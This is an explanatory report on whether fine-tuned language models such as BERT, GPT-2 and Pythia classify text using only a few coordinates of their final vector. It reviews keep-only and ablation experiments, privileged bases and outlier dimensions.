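# Do fine-tuned language models classify with only a few dimensions, and are those dimensions meaningful?

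## How a fine-tuned model turns a representation into a class

Fine-tuning means taking a language model already trained on large amounts of general text and training it further, on a smaller set of labelled examples, for one job. A common job is classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, or which of four news sections an article belongs to. Just before it assigns a class, the model holds the text as a list of numbers, 768 in many of the models researchers have studied. That list is the text's *representation*, and each number is a *coordinate*. Papers also call a coordinate a dimension, a unit or a neuron.

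In *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, Matton and de Oliveira (2019) reported that a classifier using only one to five of the 768 coordinates often does about as well as one using all of them. Later work found similar results in other models. These results leave open which models and tasks need only a few coordinates, and whether the trained model itself depends on those coordinates or they only carry enough information for a separate classifier. They also leave open whether the model's own axes are special or another set would work just as well.

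### From text to vector

Many of these experiments use BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a type of network called a transformer. Its tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and puts an extra "classification token" in front. The network keeps one vector for each token and revises all of them at each layer. BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, has twelve layers, and each vector has 768 numbers. At each layer, information flows between tokens in both directions, so the classification token's final vector, h, can depend on the whole text.

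Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that h, the vector at the classification token, is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. BERT is first trained to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another, and only the second task uses h.

In GPT-2, tokens receive information only from tokens to their left, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. The GPT-2 classifier in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, therefore takes h from the last token that is not padding (filler added to make texts the same length).

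### The linear head

Fine-tuning adds a *head* that turns h into a class. In the standard design, the head is a single linear layer. For two classes and 768 coordinates, it has 1,536 weights, compared with the 110 million parameters already in BERT-base. Devlin and colleagues train all the parameters together, so the network below the head learns to produce vectors that this simple layer can classify.

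The rule is a weighted sum. For each class the head computes a score, the *logit*:

logit = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here d is the number of coordinates, the w's are that class's weights, and b is a constant. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so one can subtract one class's weights from the other's and classify by the sign of the resulting logit.

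Suppose a model had three coordinates instead of 768, and b = 0.3.

| Coordinate | Value h | Weight w | Contribution w × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, and the constant brings the logit to 1.8, so the model assigns the positive class. Each coordinate contributes its weight times its value, so neither number alone determines the contribution. Coordinate 3 has the largest weight in absolute size, but coordinate 1 contributes three times as much.

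Contributions can be positive or negative, and in real models much of their total can cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the score for a predicted next word into contributions from a transformer's internal components, which are units inside the layers rather than coordinates of the final vector. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted word totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Ranking components by absolute size would therefore mostly rank contributions that cancel each other.

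This calculation is exact only for the vector that the head receives, which in BERT is often not h itself. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a "pooler" between the last layer and the head. It consists of another linear layer followed by the function tanh, which maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. *bert_pooler*, a documentation page for the AllenNLP software library, treats this step as part of BERT itself. Each of the 768 numbers after the pooler depends on all 768 numbers before it, so "coordinate 17 of the classification vector" can mean two different quantities, depending on whether an experimenter measures before or after the pooler.

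The breakdown of the logit shows that coordinate 1 had the value 2.0 and added 3.0, but it also doesn't show which earlier computation produced the 2.0. Oskin makes this point about his own decomposition, which counts what a component writes directly into the output but leaves out how later layers used what it wrote.

### Coordinates and directions

A *direction* is any weighted combination of coordinates. With the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the vector in the example above has the value 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × (−1.0) = 0.4 along that direction. A coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

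The difference between a direction and a coordinate matters because a model with a two-class linear head always classifies with one direction, whatever the task and however well it performs. The head's output depends on h only through a weighted sum, and the weights define that direction. With K classes, the decision depends on at most K − 1 directions, since only differences between logits affect it. The claim that one coordinate is enough is much stronger, and the form of the head doesn't guarantee it, because the head's direction could have non-zero weight on all 768 coordinates.

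### Why accuracy cannot single out a set of axes

A vector's coordinates depend on the choice of axes. The axes in which the model stores its vectors are its *native basis*. Rotating them gives a *rotated basis*, which mixes the coordinates but keeps the distances between vectors the same.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the head's weights are (2, 0) and b = 0, so only coordinate 1 affects its output. Rotating all the vectors and the weights together by 45 degrees changes the weights to (1.41, 1.41).

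| Text | Native vector | Native contributions | Rotated vector | Rotated contributions | Logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | 2 + 0 | (−1.41, 2.83) | −2 + 4 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −2 + 0 | (−2.12, 0.71) | −3 + 1 | −2 |

The two models produce identical logits, so they always make the same decisions. In the native version, a single coordinate determines the class, while in the rotated version both coordinates have equal weight and neither classifies both texts correctly alone. The first gives text A a negative score, and the second gives text B a positive one. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) state the general case in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. In a network made only of linear layers, the layer after a rotation can undo it exactly, so a single neuron could represent anything without changing the network's output.

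The accuracy of the whole model therefore cannot show that its native axes are special, because infinitely many rotated versions have the same accuracy. The accuracy obtained from only a few coordinates does change under rotation, so it gives some evidence about whether the axes are special.

### Privileged and meaningful bases

Real networks are not purely linear. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a basis *privileged* when the architecture makes its axes different from other directions. The usual cause is an activation function, an operation such as tanh that acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating a vector, applying tanh and rotating back does not give the same result as applying tanh alone, so the next layer can no longer compensate for the rotation by adjusting its weights. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They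 rotated layers before their activation functions and retrained everything above, but the retraining failed to repair the damage.

Elhage and colleagues count the units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks as privileged, because an activation function acts on them. They do not count the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, as privileged. The final vectors of BERT and GPT-2 come out of this stream, so apart from BERT's tanh step, the architecture alone gives little reason to expect their axes to differ from other directions. Training may also make the axes distinctive. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out that the widely used Adam optimizer works coordinate by coordinate and may nudge features towards the native axes. They measured twelve language models and found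 that the axes were somewhere between arbitrary and fully fixed. In what follows, a privileged basis is a native basis that either architecture or training makes different from a random rotation of it.

A basis is *meaningful* if its individual axes correspond to features a person can interpret or to steps the model uses. A privileged basis is not necessarily meaningful. For example, a coordinate with a hundred times the variance of its neighbours (in the extreme, an *outlier dimension*) distinguishes the native basis from a random rotation, whether or not that coordinate corresponds to anything a person could name. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about activation functions, which encourage features to align with the axes but don't guarantee that they will.

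The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), for example, calls the neuron basis "meaningful" because single neurons predict compound words better than random combinations of neurons do. By the definitions here, that is evidence of a privileged basis, but it doesn't establish what any one neuron represents.

### Keeping and removing coordinates

Two kinds of experiment test the role of a set of coordinates in classification. A *keep-only test* classifies from those coordinates alone, and they are sufficient if accuracy holds up. A *removal test*, or ablation, deletes or overwrites them and leaves the rest in place, and they are necessary if accuracy falls. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes sufficiency and necessity as the standard criteria for evaluating a *circuit*, a small set of internal components held responsible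 for some behaviour.

In the three-coordinate example, both tests indicate that coordinate 1 determines the class. Keeping only coordinate 1 gives 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3, which is still positive. Removing it gives −0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −1.2, which flips the class.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can easily disagree. If three coordinates all equal +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, with equal weights and no constant, any one of them is sufficient to classify a text. None is necessary, because the other two still give the right answer when one is removed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) likewise concludes from a mathematical model that, where the code is redundant, a harmless removal is not by itself evidence that a component is unimportant. Even for a single prediction, the two tests can pick out sets of different sizes. In the main model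 in Oskin's paper, which is about the size of GPT-2, eight components are enough to produce the predicted word when he zeroes every other component at that position, while the set whose removal changes the word has thirteen.

Both tests leave the experimenter a good deal of freedom, and the choices can decide the outcome.

If a coordinate is chosen from 768 because it scores best on the test data, part of its score will be luck. Matton and de Oliveira avoid this by choosing coordinates with five-fold cross-validation on the training data. They fit on four fifths of the data, score on the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have scored on every fifth. There are about two trillion ways to pick five coordinates out of 768, so they choose greedily, starting with the best single coordinate and repeatedly adding the one that improves the score most. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific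 Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) pick the coordinate with the highest variance, without using the labels, and score it on data they did not use to fit their decision rule.

A trained classification head needs a number in every position, so a deleted value must be replaced. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can mislead. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, for attention heads, that zeroing a component removes both its average and its variation from text to text, whereas replacing it with its mean removes only the variation. In the first example, zeroing coordinate 1 flipped the class. If that coordinate averages 1.8 over all texts, setting it to 1.8 instead gives 2.7 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the class stays the same. The flip came from removing a constant that the head's trained weights depend on, and had little to do with this particular text. A third option is to copy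 the value from another, randomly chosen text, which keeps the coordinate within its normal range but makes it independent of the input. The choice does not always matter. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions.

**Comparing with a random set.** Removing any large enough set of components does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore subtract the damage done by removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and count only the remaining damage as evidence that the chosen components are necessary. Tests that keep only the chosen components need the same control. Oskin's result with eight components is impressive largely because eight random ones never produced the predicted word in his 115 test cases.

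**Refitting the readout.** The *readout* is the rule that turns the coordinates into a class. It can be the model's own trained head or a new classifier that the experimenter fits to the remaining coordinates. In the rotated table above, neither coordinate classified both texts correctly under the existing head, but a new threshold at −1.8 on the first coordinate separates them. (A threshold can separate any two different numbers, but success is not guaranteed with thousands of texts.) A refitted readout measures what information the coordinates contain, while the original head measures how the model uses that information. Matton and de Oliveira fitted a new softmax classifier to the coordinates they kept, and Rudman and colleagues fitted a new threshold, so neither keep-only test used the model's own head for scoring.

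## BERT with one to five coordinates kept

Two papers, published six years apart, tested BERT-base after discarding almost all of its coordinates. BERT-base dates from 2018 and is small by current standards, so its results may not carry over to larger models. Matton and de Oliveira fitted a new classifier to the coordinates they kept, while Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, kept the model's own trained head and set the other coordinates to zero. Both papers describe a linear head applied directly to the classification token's vector, and neither mentions a pooler.

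### A new classifier on the best coordinates

Matton and de Oliveira used three datasets. IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews, AG-news contains articles from four news sections, and DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. For each dataset, they fine-tuned all of BERT together with a linear head, then removed the head. They picked coordinates with their greedy search on the training data, fitted a new linear classifier to those coordinates alone, and scored it on the test set. They ran the same procedure on BERT before fine-tuning. The greedy search for five coordinates compares only 3,830 sets, so a better five may exist. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

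| Dataset (classes) | Before: all 768 | Before: best one | Before: best five | After: all 768 | After: best one | After: best five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2) | 88.0 | 67.0 | 77.4 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| AG-news (4) | 90.4 | 43.5 | 70.3 | 94.7 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| DBpedia (14) | 99.02 | 17.67 | 53.67 | 99.33 | 60.9 | 99.0 |

On IMDB, a single coordinate of the fine-tuned model did as well as all 768. Keeping five added a tenth of a point, or about 25 of the 25,000 test reviews. One coordinate was not enough on AG-news, but five came within 0.4 points of the full vector. On DBpedia, one coordinate gave the right category about three times in five. Five were nearly enough, with an error rate of 1.0% compared with 0.67% for the full vector.

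The DBpedia row shows most clearly what fine-tuning does. Before fine-tuning, a classifier using all 768 coordinates scored 99.02%, so the vector already contained the information that separates the categories. But the five coordinates the search found scored only 53.67%. After fine-tuning, five coordinates were enough to score 99.0%.

A single coordinate can separate more than two classes. Each class's score is a straight-line function of the coordinate's value h, w × h + b, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Four such lines can divide the range of h into four intervals, one per class, so the classifier works if most texts in each class fall in that class's interval. If the best AG-news coordinate had perfectly separated one section from the other three but carried no information for telling those three apart, accuracy would have been 50% with sections of equal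 size, because the classifier would get every article in that section right and a third of the rest by guessing. The actual accuracy was 83.6%. For DBpedia, the same reasoning gives 14%, and the actual accuracy was 60.9%.

Matton and de Oliveira also tried directions instead of coordinates. They applied principal component analysis to BERT's vectors for a large sample of Wikipedia sentences. Without using any class labels, this method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the fine-tuned models, a classifier using the first five components came within 0.004 percentage points, or one review, of the accuracy of one using all components on IMDB. The gap was 0.35 points on AG-news and 1.05 on DBpedia, where using 25 components reduced it to 0.02. The directions in which a fine-tuned model's vectors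 vary most, even on unrelated text, therefore also separate the classes well.

They then compared each component's share of the total variance before and after fine-tuning. On IMDB, only the first component's share grew. On AG-news the first four shares grew, and on DBpedia the first 13 grew or held steady. Since the datasets have 2, 4 and 14 classes, the paper proposes that the vectors come to occupy roughly as many dimensions as there are classes, but calls this a hypothesis "without substantive testing". Classifiers given as many coordinates as classes reached accuracies of 93.7%, 94.3% and 99.2%, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

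A simpler explanation for these counts may be that fine-tuning stretches the vectors along the directions that the head can use. The head can use at most one fewer direction than there are classes, which is 1, 3 and 13 on these datasets, and two of the three counts match exactly. Either way, the number of classes is not the minimum number of coordinates needed, because five were nearly enough for 14 categories.

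### Fifty coordinates that do the same job

On IMDB, many coordinates classified almost as well as the best one. When Matton and de Oliveira fitted a separate classifier to each coordinate, about 7% of them (some 54) exceeded 93% accuracy, and only one exceeded 93.6%. They scored the coordinates on the test set for this comparison, so a few probably exceeded 93% by chance. With 25,000 reviews, though, chance would change a coordinate's accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

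This is *redundancy*, where many coordinates repeat the same class signal. In *concentration*, a few coordinates hold the signal and the others lack it. A keep-only test that reports only the best coordinate cannot distinguish redundancy from concentration, because one coordinate is enough in both cases. Counting the coordinates that do nearly as well as the best one can distinguish them, and on IMDB the count clearly indicates redundancy.

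Most of the coordinates also seem to fail on the same reviews. If five coordinates were each right 93% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote among them would be right 99.7% of the time. The greedy search could add any of the coordinates nearly as accurate as the best one, but the five it chose gained only 0.1 points.

In an early follow-up, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) pooled the 9,984 coordinates of BERT-base's embedding layer and twelve later layers. They ranked the coordinates by the weights of a fitted classifier, then looked for the fewest top-ranked coordinates that let a new classifier keep at least 97% of the full accuracy. For the classification tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, they took the vectors from fine-tuned models. Ten coordinates were enough for recognising duplicate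 questions and 30 for sentiment, while a small textual-entailment task took 320. On MNLI, a much larger entailment task, accuracy was 81.8% with 30 coordinates and 81.7% with all 9,984. These counts are upper limits, since using a single ranking is a much weaker search than trying out combinations. Dalvi and colleagues also used "redundant" more broadly than this report does, to include coordinates irrelevant to the task.

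### The trained head with two or three coordinates

In all these experiments, a new classifier replaced the head trained with BERT. Fukuhata and Kano tested whether the original head still works when it receives only two or three coordinates. They fine-tuned BERT-base normally on eight GLUE tasks, with all 768 coordinates. They then randomly sampled small sets of coordinates, zeroed all the others, and ranked the sets by their score on validation data. They scored the best sets on separate test data.

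The 768 coordinates form 294,528 possible pairs. According to the paper's appendix, Fukuhata and Kano tried 1% of them (2,945) on the three largest tasks, MNLI, QQP and QNLI, and 5% (14,726) on the other five. The table shows the test score of the pair that did best on validation data. It also shows the lowest score among five full models trained from different random seeds, to give a rough idea of how much scores vary with the random seed alone. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations multiplied by 100 and guessing scores about 0.

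| Task | What the model judges | All 768 | Lowest of five full models | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 94.8 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 53.1 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 67.5 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 77.9 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 88.7 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
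| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 90.1 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 88.8 | 88.2 | 86.1 |
| MNLI | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 83.2 | 83.1 | 75.1 |

The paper slightly overstates the result when it calls the pairs nearly equivalent to the full vector on every task except MNLI. The best pair scores within the full models' normal variation on CoLA and RTE, and just below it on SST-2. On MRPC, QNLI, QQP and STS-B, it scores between 0.8 and 2.1 points below the worst full model. These losses are still small for a head that keeps only 2 of its 768 inputs. The MNLI loss is much larger, at 8.1 points, or more than 3,000 additional wrong answers on a test set of about 40,000.

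There are 75,202,816 possible triples, and the number searched varied. The appendix lists 75 triples for two different sampling rates, but one of these entries should be 752, the number in the results tables. The next table again gives the test score of the set with the best validation score.

| Task | 75 triples | 752 | 7,520 | 75,202 | All 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
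| CoLA | 49.5 | 50.8 | 54.4 | 58.5 | 53.1 |
| RTE | 62.1 | 63.9 | 62.1 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| MRPC | 77.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| STS-B | 83.6 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 88.8 |
| QNLI | 87.7 | 88.3 | – | – | 88.7 |
| QQP | 87.5 | 88.7 | – | – | 90.1 |
| MNLI | 71.2 | 78.8 | – | – | 83.2 |

For SST-2, a search of 75 triples of coordinates found one that scored within half a point of the full model. This is hard to explain if a single coordinate carried the sentiment signal. A random triple would include that coordinate with probability 3/768, so 75 triples would include it 0.3 times on average. But at least five of the 75 triples scored 93% or more on validation data. Useful coordinates must be common in this model, as they were in Matton and de Oliveira's model for IMDB.

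On MNLI, by contrast, the score rose by 7.6 points when the search grew from 75 triples to 752. Fukuhata and Kano stopped there, after trying about one in 100,000 of the possible triples, so the best triple could score considerably higher than 78.8%.

On CoLA, three coordinates scored 58.5, while none of the five full models scored above 54.5. Discarding 765 coordinates cannot have added information about grammar, so the higher score probably comes from extra tuning during the search. Setting coordinates to zero shifts the balance between the answers "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", and a search guided by validation labels will favour triples for which the shift happens to help. The full models were not tuned this way, so a fairer comparison would readjust the full head's constant on the same validation data.

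### What a search over many sets can prove

Luck can raise the best of thousands of validation scores more when the validation set is small. If 14,726 classifiers tossed a coin for every answer on RTE's roughly 277 validation examples, the best would score about 62%. On SST-2's roughly 6,800 validation sentences, the best would score only about 52%. A validation score of 94.8% on SST-2 is therefore far above what luck could produce, while 70.4% on RTE is partly due to luck.

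Scoring the chosen sets on test data that was not used in the search corrects for this. On RTE, the five best pairs averaged 67.2% on validation data and 64.0% on test data, even though the full model did slightly better on test data. On MNLI, which has much larger splits, the five best pairs lost only 0.3 points on average. The correction works only if test scores play no part in choosing the set, and scores on a small test set are still imprecise. In the table above, one triple scored 69.0% on RTE and the full model scored 67.5%, a difference of four examples, while the next four triples in the ranking scored between 61.4% and 64.3%.

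A confirmed result shows that some well-chosen set of coordinates can match the full vector, which is all Fukuhata and Kano claim in their limitations section. It doesn't show that the set is unique or that a typical set would do as well. It also doesn't show how the full model reaches its answers, since the head normally receives all 768 coordinates.

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also disagree about individual texts. Fukuhata and Kano looked at CoLA sentences that the full model classified correctly but all five of the best pairs of coordinates got wrong. They found grammatical sentences with unusual word order or missing words, such as "robin will eat cabbage but she won't ice cream", which the pairs classified as ungrammatical. The best pair still had a higher overall CoLA score than the full model, so it must have made up for these errors on other sentences. The discarded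 coordinates evidently affected which sentences the model got right, although the overall score doesn't reflect this.

### Where the redundancy comes from

Dropout could explain the redundancy, because it trains a network not to rely on any one number. At each training step, it sets a random share of the numbers in the network to zero, 10% in this case. Fukuhata and Kano compared fine-tuning with and without dropout on MRPC. Dropout produced slightly more high-scoring pairs, but the overall pattern was the same, so they concluded that it is not essential to the redundancy. However, they varied dropout only in fine-tuning. BERT's developers also used it in pre-training, which could have caused redundancy.

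The changes that fine-tuning makes inside the network matter much more. When Fukuhata and Kano froze the pre-trained network and trained only two new layers on top, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.4% on SST-2 and from 83.2% to 54.5% on MNLI, and the CoLA score dropped to zero. The size of the drop depends on the task and the set-up, since Matton and de Oliveira's frozen BERT still reached 88.0% on IMDB with a single linear layer. But both papers find that classifying well from this vector, and especially from a few of its coordinates, depends on training the layers below the head.

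Fukuhata and Kano also took two coordinates of the classification token's vector from an earlier layer and fed them directly to the final head. On SST-2, the best pair scored 93.6% from layer 11, 91.7% from layer 10 and 81.0% from layer 9. On CoLA, the score fell from 52.1 at layer 10 to 12.2 at layer 9. On MNLI, the drop came earlier, from 75.1% at layer 12 to 67.5% at layer 11.

The head was trained only on layer-12 vectors, yet it also worked on vectors from layers 10 and 11. This fits the picture of the residual stream, where a coordinate can keep its role from one layer to the next. The paper also reports a marked drop for RTE at layer 11, but this is probably noise. The best pair's test score fell from 66.8% at layer 9 to 62.5% at layer 10 and 58.8% at layer 11, although the signal is supposed to build up through the layers.

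On most tasks, the classification token is not essential either. Fukuhata and Kano also trained models whose head received the token vector with the largest norm (its length) instead of the classification token's vector. Performance held up on every task except RTE, where accuracy fell from 67.5% to 56.3%.

The last experiment tested whether redundancy leaves room for several tasks. Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned a model on one task, replaced its head, and fine-tuned it again on a second. Accuracy on the second task barely suffered. Whatever the first task was, accuracy ended between 82.3% and 83.2% when the second task was MNLI, and between 94.7% and 95.1% when it was SST-2. They conclude that fine-tuning preserves what the model learned earlier, and they credit redundancy for this. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured accuracy only on the second task. The results show that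 the first round of training did little harm to the second, but they would have to test the model on the first task again to find out whether it still remembered it.

### Removing one coordinate from a good triple

Fukuhata and Kano next tried to identify which coordinates matter most. For each task, they took the ten best triples, removed one coordinate at a time and measured the drop in performance on validation data. Some removals caused large drops. They labelled the five coordinates whose removal caused the largest drops "effective" and tested all ten pairs of these. If each effective coordinate carried a strong class signal that the head could use, the pairs should have performed well.

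On SST-2 they mostly did. Coordinates 294 and 606 together scored 93.6%, though 120 and 704 managed only 68.1%. Elsewhere, the effective coordinates were often worse than pairs from the random search, as these test scores show:

| Task | Best pair of effective coordinates | Best pair from random search | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 77.9 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| QNLI | 73.2 | 87.9 | 88.7 |
| MNLI | 72.2 | 75.1 | 83.2 |
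| STS-B | 58.8 | 86.1 | 88.8 |

Effective pairs fell far short of the full vector on QQP, QNLI and STS-B as well as MNLI, but on CoLA the best pair scored 58.8, above the full model's 53.1. These results contradict the paper's text, which states that effective pairs performed comparably to the full vector on all tasks except MNLI and CoLA.

The failure makes sense because a large drop after removal shows only that this particular head needed the coordinate when reading this particular triple. It may have needed the coordinate for its class signal, or because the coordinate's average value offset those of the other two, bringing the total near the point where the head switches from one answer to the other. In the second case, the coordinate is useful only when combined with others whose averages it offsets.

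Some MRPC scores suggest that offsets do affect the results. With only coordinates 260 and 377 kept, the head was right just 27.7% of the time on a task with two possible answers. Missing information alone cannot explain this, since random guessing would score about 50%. The head chose the wrong answer so often that reversing all its answers would have given 72.3%.

### Refitted and original readouts compared

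One coordinate may be enough to classify texts with a newly fitted classifier but not with the original head. Suppose a coordinate is 4 in every positive text and 2 in every negative one, its weight in the trained head is 1, and the head's constant is 0. Suppose also that the other 767 coordinates together add −3 to every logit. The full logit is then 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones, so the model classifies every text correctly. Setting the other coordinates to zero changes the logits to 4 and 2, so the original head classifies every text as positive. A new classifier fitted to the same coordinate would put its threshold at 3 and make no mistakes.

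The original head is thus a stricter test of a given set of coordinates than a refitted readout. The coordinates must contain information about the class, the head's existing weights must combine them sensibly, and their averages must happen to balance around the head's constant. This is partly why Fukuhata and Kano had to search thousands of pairs. We learn more about the trained model when a pair passes this test than when a refitted classifier succeeds, because the head must already weight those two coordinates in a way that separates the classes.

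This difference complicates comparing the papers. Matton and de Oliveira lost nothing on IMDB with one refitted coordinate, and Fukuhata and Kano lost 0.6 points on SST-2, also a sentiment task, with two coordinates and the original head. These results agree well, given that the second test was harder to pass. On MNLI, however, the 8.1-point loss has at least three possible causes. The task may need more than two coordinates, the 99% of pairs that the search didn't try may include better ones, or the original head may be unable to use information that a new classifier could extract. The improvement with more triples shows that search size matters. Dalvi and colleagues' result with refitted coordinates shows that a small set can hold all the information needed for MNLI, but they used 30 coordinates rather than two and could choose them from any layer.

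Neither paper compares the original head with a refitted one on the same coordinates of the same fine-tuned model. That comparison would distinguish between these explanations. If the refitted head recovered most of the 8.1 points, the two coordinates would contain the information and the original head would be failing to use it. If it did not, those two coordinates would be too few for any linear classifier.

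## One high-variance dimension as the whole classifier

The experiments on BERT used class labels to help choose which coordinates to keep. Rudman and colleagues instead chose a single coordinate without labels, the one whose value varies most from text to text, and tested whether a threshold on it could replace the whole classifier. Researchers already disagreed about how much such coordinates matter. One group had found that removing them severely harms a model's performance, and another that they hardly affect its predictions.

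### Three earlier studies of outlier dimensions

Each BERT layer ends with *LayerNorm*, which shifts and rescales the vector to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose scale and constant both lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

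They fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE tasks, then set the scales and constants of coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in all twelve layers. This changes 48 parameters out of 110 million. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2% on MNLI and from 92.5% to 71.7% on SST-2. Zeroing random pairs of other coordinates changed these scores by 0.3 points or less on average. When they zeroed coordinates 308 and 381 before fine-tuning instead, the models scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points below normal. BERT can therefore learn these tasks without the two coordinates, but a model fine-tuned with them loses much of its accuracy when they are removed.

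Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, came to a very different view. They began with cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors u and v are:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. Each coordinate adds one term to the sum, so we can calculate its share of the total. For random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, one coordinate supplied 76% of the average similarity in GPT-2's last layer. In layer 11 of XLNet, another twelve-layer transformer, one coordinate supplied more than 99%. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate is 180 for two tokens, their similarity will be about 0.99, almost regardless of the other 767 coordinates.

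Timkey and van Schijndel then zeroed one coordinate at a time in a single late layer and measured how far the model's word probabilities shifted across 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT's last layer.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they removed coordinates in different places. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them in every layer. When they zeroed them only in BERT's last layer, language modelling did not suffer much either. Most of the damage must therefore arise because later layers compute with these coordinates, so it is not evidence that the final classifier reads the class from them.

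Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the removal experiment with five fine-tuning runs and found similar damage, with MNLI accuracy falling from 84.5% to 58.4%. They also found that the size of the two coordinates is related to how often a token occurs in the pre-training text. To test this link, they pre-trained a smaller BERT from scratch, once on ordinary text and once on text with many common tokens replaced by rare ones. Removing the most damaging outlier lowered MNLI accuracy by 12.7 points in the first model and by only 2.4 points in the second.

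These papers define outliers differently. Kovaleva and colleagues used LayerNorm parameters, Timkey and van Schijndel used each dimension's share of cosine similarity, and Puccetti and colleagues also required that removing the dimension do unusual damage. Rudman and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. A dimension that meets this variance threshold after fine-tuning is not necessarily one whose removal severely impairs BERT.

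### A threshold on one coordinate

Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on five two-class GLUE tasks, with four random seeds each, for a total of 160 fine-tuned models. Four of the eight are BERT and its variants. RoBERTa revises BERT's training recipe, ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. The other four process text from left to right. They are GPT-2 and three models from the open Pythia family, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

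For each fine-tuned model, they took the final vectors of 500 training texts, found the coordinate ρ with the highest variance, and calculated its mean μ_ρ. They then classified each text by the value x_ρ of that coordinate:

class 0 if x_ρ ≤ μ_ρ + ε

class 1 if x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε

They tried every threshold ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, letting either class be the one above it. They kept the rule with the highest training accuracy and scored it on GLUE's validation data.

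The table shows the full model's accuracy followed by the threshold's, in percent. The "average loss" is the drop in accuracy divided by the full model's accuracy, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Average loss | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.85 | 91.77 → 91.69 | 87.80 → 85.90 | 89.38 → 86.91 | 61.64 → 59.74 | 78.92 → 74.08 |
| ALBERT | 6.12 | 91.90 → 84.32 | 91.28 → 88.16 | 90.01 → 85.37 | 66.70 → 63.09 | 87.01 → 79.72 |
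| Pythia-160M | 7.48 | 89.25 → 86.64 | 85.41 → 82.87 | 89.12 → 85.77 | 61.82 → 50.00 | 74.69 → 68.26 |
| Pythia-410M | 11.44 | 94.53 → 92.19 | 91.41 → 91.41 | 85.94 → 80.47 | 71.88 → 47.66 | 79.68 → 63.28 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.58 | 87.30 → 72.62 | 80.14 → 62.93 | 86.88 → 70.93 | 55.14 → 53.97 | 70.71 → 68.75 |
| BERT | 16.33 | 91.86 → 77.58 | 90.11 → 69.69 | 90.13 → 68.27 | 61.01 → 55.60 | 84.80 → 76.04 |
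| DistilBERT | 19.12 | 90.14 → 54.39 | 86.48 → 66.12 | 89.12 → 71.70 | 55.14 → 52.44 | 81.56 → 75.06 |
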